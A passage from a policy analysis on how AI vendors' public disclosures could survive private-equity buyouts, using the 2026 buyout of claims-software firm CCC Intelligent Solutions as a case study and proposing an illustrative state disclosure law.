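The shareholder rules would do little about buyouts, however, because a company with one owner is far below even the old limit. Even if the SEC also counted the private equity fund's own investors, it might find only a few dozen or a few hundred pension funds and insurers. The fund could also put money into the company under the statutory exemption, which a cap on Regulation D would not affect. The plan would therefore cover companies that raise money from many investors without listing, but miss most that leave the exchange.

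### Cost, purpose and the SEC's current direction

Based on the average in the Nasdaq survey, three quarterly reports would cost a company about $1 million a year. That is about 0.004 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, but 10 per cent of the revenue of a vendor that takes in $10 million. A company that reports must also pay for audits and legal advice, and it faces a greater risk of lawsuits. These burdens are a good reason to exempt small companies, but only a weak one for exempting a company as large as OpenAI.

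A more serious objection is that securities law exists to protect investors, and those who put billions into OpenAI can demand its accounts before they pay. The newsletter writer dornamoini, who wants large AI developers to file SEC reports, concedes that securities law is the wrong tool for regulating AI safety. The proposed Form 8-K item depends on what is material to investors, so if a scan-reading update missed tumours at two hospitals but cost the vendor little, the vendor could stay silent. SEC reporting would mainly bring back information about money, suppliers and managers' incentives, which sector regulators seldom collect.

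The SEC's 2026 proposals would cut reporting for most listed companies, and a court has already struck down its attempt to regulate private funds more closely. Strauss and colleagues use the SEC chair's own principle to argue that AI now matters enough to investors to count as material. In Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, two of them suggest a trade in which companies stop filing quarterly reports but must file fuller annual reports and report serious events sooner. The brief discloses that O'Reilly invests in the Long-Term Stock Exchange, which proposed ending compulsory quarterly reports. The trade is sensible for readers interested in safety, who need to hear of a failure when it happens. But the SEC has proposed the cut without the AI items that were supposed to accompany it.

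### Tying the duty to activity or size

A disclosure duty survives a buyout most reliably if it never depended on shareholders. Dornamoini suggests making companies register with the SEC once they pass a threshold for revenue, valuation or number of employees, whether or not their shares trade. Congress would probably have to act, because the current trigger for registration is set by statute, although the newsletter presents the change as needing no new statute.

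Opponents can point out that Cargill, Koch and Mars are huge private companies and the country manages without seeing their accounts. Dornamoini replies that more than a million organisations run on OpenAI's technology, so its troubles would spread much further. That is a fair argument for covering OpenAI, but a threshold based on size would still miss small vendors that many hospitals rely on. A legislator concerned about patients should therefore consider how many people depend on a product as well as how much money it earns.

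California already bases a public reporting requirement for greenhouse gas emissions on company size. A 2023 law requires private and listed companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion of revenue to publish their emissions and have the figures checked by an outside party. Opponents have challenged the law in court.

The event that triggers a report needs to be one that an outsider could verify. For example, a regulator can check whether an error changed the results of 100 patients, but if the law requires reports of "significant AI failures", the company decides what is significant. The law should also list the facts that a company may never withhold, such as the description of what happened, which Tesla blacked out in nearly all its driver-assistance crash reports. The mine study suggests that an obscure government database is not enough to get reports read, so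 a vendor should publish its notices on its own website and send them to customers.

American disclosure laws can also conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated hate speech and similar content. A duty to publish dates, numbers and test results is easier to defend than a duty to give views on a disputed subject.

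### Conditions on a sale or a licence

A regulator that must approve a buyout can require the buyer to agree to keep publishing information about the company as a condition of approval, as Minnesota did in general terms for ALLETE. The condition can name specific reports, because the regulator knows which ones the company is about to stop filing. The regulator also sets the condition when the buyer most wants something from the state.

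Few AI operators need such approval. States review the sale of utilities, insurers and some hospitals, but seldom the sale of the software companies that supply them. Competition authorities review most large mergers, but their remedies have to address harm to competition. Conditions on a sale also don't cover companies that never listed, and they impose costs on one company that its competitors avoid.

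A disclosure condition can also lapse when the company is resold. Suppose a fund promises to publish a vendor's accounts for ten years and sells the vendor after four. If only the fund made the promise, the next owner can stop publishing them. The condition should bind the company itself and require any later buyer to accept it before the sale closes. It should end when the company stops providing the service, not on a fixed date, which may fall just before the next sale.

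A licence handles resale better because every owner needs one. A city could require any robotaxi company that wants a permit to publish its finances and safety tests each year. But a regulator can rarely revoke a licence when people depend on the service. If a hospital's scanners work with only one company's software, withdrawing approval for it would hurt patients first. Licence conditions therefore need fines large enough to deter violations, which the regulator can impose without shutting down the service.

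### Notice and audit rights in customers' contracts

A hospital does not have to wait for Congress. When it renews a contract, it can ask for

- notice within a few days of any serious fault, including faults the vendor finds at other hospitals
- the vendor's audited accounts each year
- an independent test of the software, or the right to commission one
- permission to share all of this with regulators and other customers
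- the right to leave without penalty if the vendor breaks these terms, including after a change of owner.

Permission to share the vendor's notices is easy to forget and is probably the contract term most valuable to outsiders. Without it, a confidentiality clause can stop a hospital from warning anyone else. A public school's contract is often open to anyone who requests it, but the vendor may argue that the notices it sends under the contract contain trade secrets.

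A large hospital chain can insist on these terms, but a rural clinic usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. Clinics can gain some bargaining power by buying through a purchasing group. The right to end the contract matters more than a refund. If a school pays $2,000 a month and the vendor hides a fault, a 10 per cent credit costs the vendor $200, while losing the school as a customer costs it $2,000 every month.

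Contracts protect only the people whose interests the customer shares. A hospital generally wants its patients' scans read correctly. But an insurer that uses software to value wrecked cars saves money when a valuation is too low, so it has less reason to demand notice of that error on the driver's behalf.

### The CCC buyout

CCC Intelligent Solutions sells software that insurers and repair shops use to handle motor claims. On 15 October 2026 it agreed to a buyout by investors led by the private equity firm GTCR and including Elliott Investment Management. The deal prices the shares at $4.6 billion, according to Claims Journal's *GTCR, Elliott Acquire Software Firm CCC for $4.6 Billion* (2026). The more widely reported figure of $6.1 billion also takes account of debt, according to Nordqvist's *GTCR and Elliott agree $6.1 billion takeover of insurance software group CCC* (2026). The companies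 expect to close the sale in the first quarter of 2027, if shareholders and regulators approve.

CCC Intelligent Solutions' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 27 of the 30 largest American motor insurers as customers. The company has developed more than 400 AI models, and over 125 insurers and 15,000 repair shops use its AI. Its software can draft a repair estimate from photographs within seconds. Other products value cars too damaged to repair, summarise medical records for injury claims and suggest the next step in disability claims. CCC released software more than 1,700 times in 2025, nearly five times a day.

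Most mistakes here would cause financial losses, not deaths. If an update lowered 10,000 valuations by $300 each, drivers would lose $3 million. Because insurers pay the claims, CCC might lose nothing, and even the proposed Form 8-K item might not require it to report the mistake.

The timing of the sale determines how much more the public will see. CCC's annual report for 2026 is due on 1 March 2027. If the sale closes by early February, the company could stop reporting in time to avoid publishing it. If it closes in late March, the report must come out first. The public had already lost one source of information by October. Nordqvist reports that, because of the deal, CCC planned to publish its third-quarter results without a call for analysts.

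The table below scores the main items from the 2025 annual report for severity, other sources and action, as before. The last row covers something CCC did not publish even while it was listed.

| Information | Other public source | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts, including $1.29 billion of debt at the end of 2025 | None, unless a listed lender reports its loans | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
| Reliance on outside cloud hosts, and on data suppliers that may have no substitute | None | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |
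| How managers and the board oversee cybersecurity | None | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 |
| Past data breaches at CCC or its cloud hosts, where claimants' medical details may be at risk | State notices, for some kinds of data | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 |
| Lawsuits alleging that CCC's valuations were too low, or challenging how insurers adjusted medical bills | Court files, case by case | 1 × 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Research and development spending, $227.5 million or 22 per cent of revenue | None | 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 |
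| Average availability of 99.9 per cent since January 2021 | Customers' own records, if they share them | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 |
| A warning that training data may be biased or insufficient | True of any AI company | 0 |
| How often valuations and estimates are wrong | None | 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

None of these losses is large, and several of the lost disclosures were less informative than they look. Availability of 99.9 per cent over five years allows about 44 hours of failure, which could be a single outage lasting nearly a whole weekend. CCC acknowledged finding errors in some products after release, but did not name the products or describe the effects.

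The public would also lose reports of particular events. CCC Intelligent Solutions (2025) used Form 8-K to announce a change to its loan agreement that December, and the loan terms could help an insurer judge whether its supplier is under financial pressure. The company also used the form to report that shareholders had approved its executives' pay by 474 million votes to 36 million, which matters little to a driver.

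The reports would stop just as CCC expands its AI. Its chief executive, Githesh Ramamurthy, said the new owners would help it speed up its work on AI, including agents. They may also invest more than public shareholders would have allowed, but outsiders will have no accounts to check whether they do.

### What insurance regulators can obtain

American states regulate insurers much more closely than the companies that sell them software. CCC stated in its annual report that some rules apply directly to using software to value cars and estimate damage from photographs. It has helped insurers through market conduct examinations, in which state officials check how an insurer treats its customers. CCC is also regulated directly in some markets, which it did not name.

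An examiner can therefore ask an insurer for its claim files, the valuation of each car and an explanation of the method. About half the states have also adopted a model bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, under which regulators expect insurers to oversee the AI they buy and to seek audit rights from suppliers. Those rights may give an official access to test results that CCC would not have put in an annual report.

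The public sees much less, because states generally publish a final examination report but keep the working papers confidential. Each report covers one insurer, so the same software fault could appear in several reports without anyone naming CCC. Examiners also have little reason to collect CCC's accounts or a list of its suppliers. Because CCC is not an insurer, its sale would not normally need an insurance commissioner's approval, and the state has no obvious opportunity to attach conditions.

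### An illustrative draft

The following duties are illustrative. They are not legal text, and no regulator has proposed them. A state could apply them to every company whose software handles more than 100,000 motor claims a year there. This would cover CCC and its competitors, whoever owned them.

1. **Errors.** The company must publish a notice within 10 business days of finding that a software error changed the result of 100 or more claims. The notice must give the product, the dates, the states, and whether people received too little or too much.
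2. **Yearly test.** An independent tester approved by the insurance commissioner must compare a random sample of 1,000 valuations with the prices of similar cars that actually sold. The company must publish the full results.
3. **Outages and intrusions.** The company must tell its customers within 72 hours if a product fails for more than four hours, or if an intruder reaches claimants' data or alters a model. It must publish the cause within 30 days, but may omit details that would help an attacker.
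4. **Accounts, suppliers and security.** Within 120 days of its year-end, the company must publish audited accounts, name any supplier it could not replace within 90 days, and state which executive is responsible for security and for checking contractors.
5. **Legal cases.** Every three months, the company must list all lawsuits and official investigations about its valuations, medical bill reviews or handling of data, with their case numbers, however small the sums.
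6. **New owners.** These duties bind the company whoever owns it. Before any sale closes, the buyer must confirm this in writing and the company must publish the buyer's name.

The commissioner would need a penalty that a large company would notice. A fine of 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for each week of delay would cost CCC about $1.1 million a week, based on the 2025 revenue of $1.057 billion reported in Coverager's *CCC Intelligent Solutions crosses $1 billion in revenue*. Massachusetts once fined Steward $1,000 a week without success.

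The duties would cost much less than full SEC reporting. CCC's lenders will almost certainly demand audited accounts anyway. Even at $200 per valuation, the yearly test of 1,000 valuations would cost $200,000, or about 0.02 per cent of revenue. A new competitor would stay exempt until it passed 100,000 claims.

### Where the draft could fail

The word "error" is the weakest point. Drivers suing over low valuations object to CCC's method, but CCC could answer that the software worked as designed and that there was no error to report. The yearly test addresses this by comparing the software's valuations with real prices, whatever the cause of a difference. The company and the tester would still argue about which cars are similar, so the commissioner should set the rules for choosing them before the test begins.

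A company can also avoid finding errors by not looking for them. A random sample of 1,000 would probably reveal a fault that affects one car in 20, but could easily miss one that affects a single unusual model. Insurers and repair shops should therefore be able to report suspected errors directly to the commissioner without breaking their contracts.

CCC might claim that its suppliers' names are trade secrets. The commissioner could let it withhold a name but still make it publish what the supplier provides and how long replacing the supplier would take. To make sure someone reads the notices, the state could require insurers to print a link to them on every valuation they send to a driver.

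Resale is a realistic concern. Vinn (2026) reports in *CCC Intelligent Solutions Agrees to $6.1B Take-Private Deal with GTCR, Elliott* that the private equity firm Advent bought CCC in 2017 and took it public in 2021. If GTCR and Elliott hold CCC for as long before selling, it could have a new owner in 2031. A three-year promise made at closing would have expired by then, but a duty in state law would still apply. Another public listing would require CCC to file SEC reports again, as the 2021 listing did.

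A state can write a disclosure law that still applies after a buyout by basing it on revenue, as California's emissions law does. CCC's annual report mentions that law as one that might affect the company, whose 2025 revenue was just above the $1 billion threshold. After the buyout, CCC might therefore have to publish its greenhouse gas emissions but not how often it undervalues cars.

No legislature is likely to pass the draft before the sale closes. Insurers could act sooner by writing the notices, the test and permission to publish into their contracts. CCC acknowledges that its largest customers have significant bargaining power. But its contracts with insurers average three to five years, so only about a fifth to a third would come up for renewal each year. A commissioner could speed this up by asking each insurer, at its next examination, whether it would learn of an error that CCC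 had found at another insurer.
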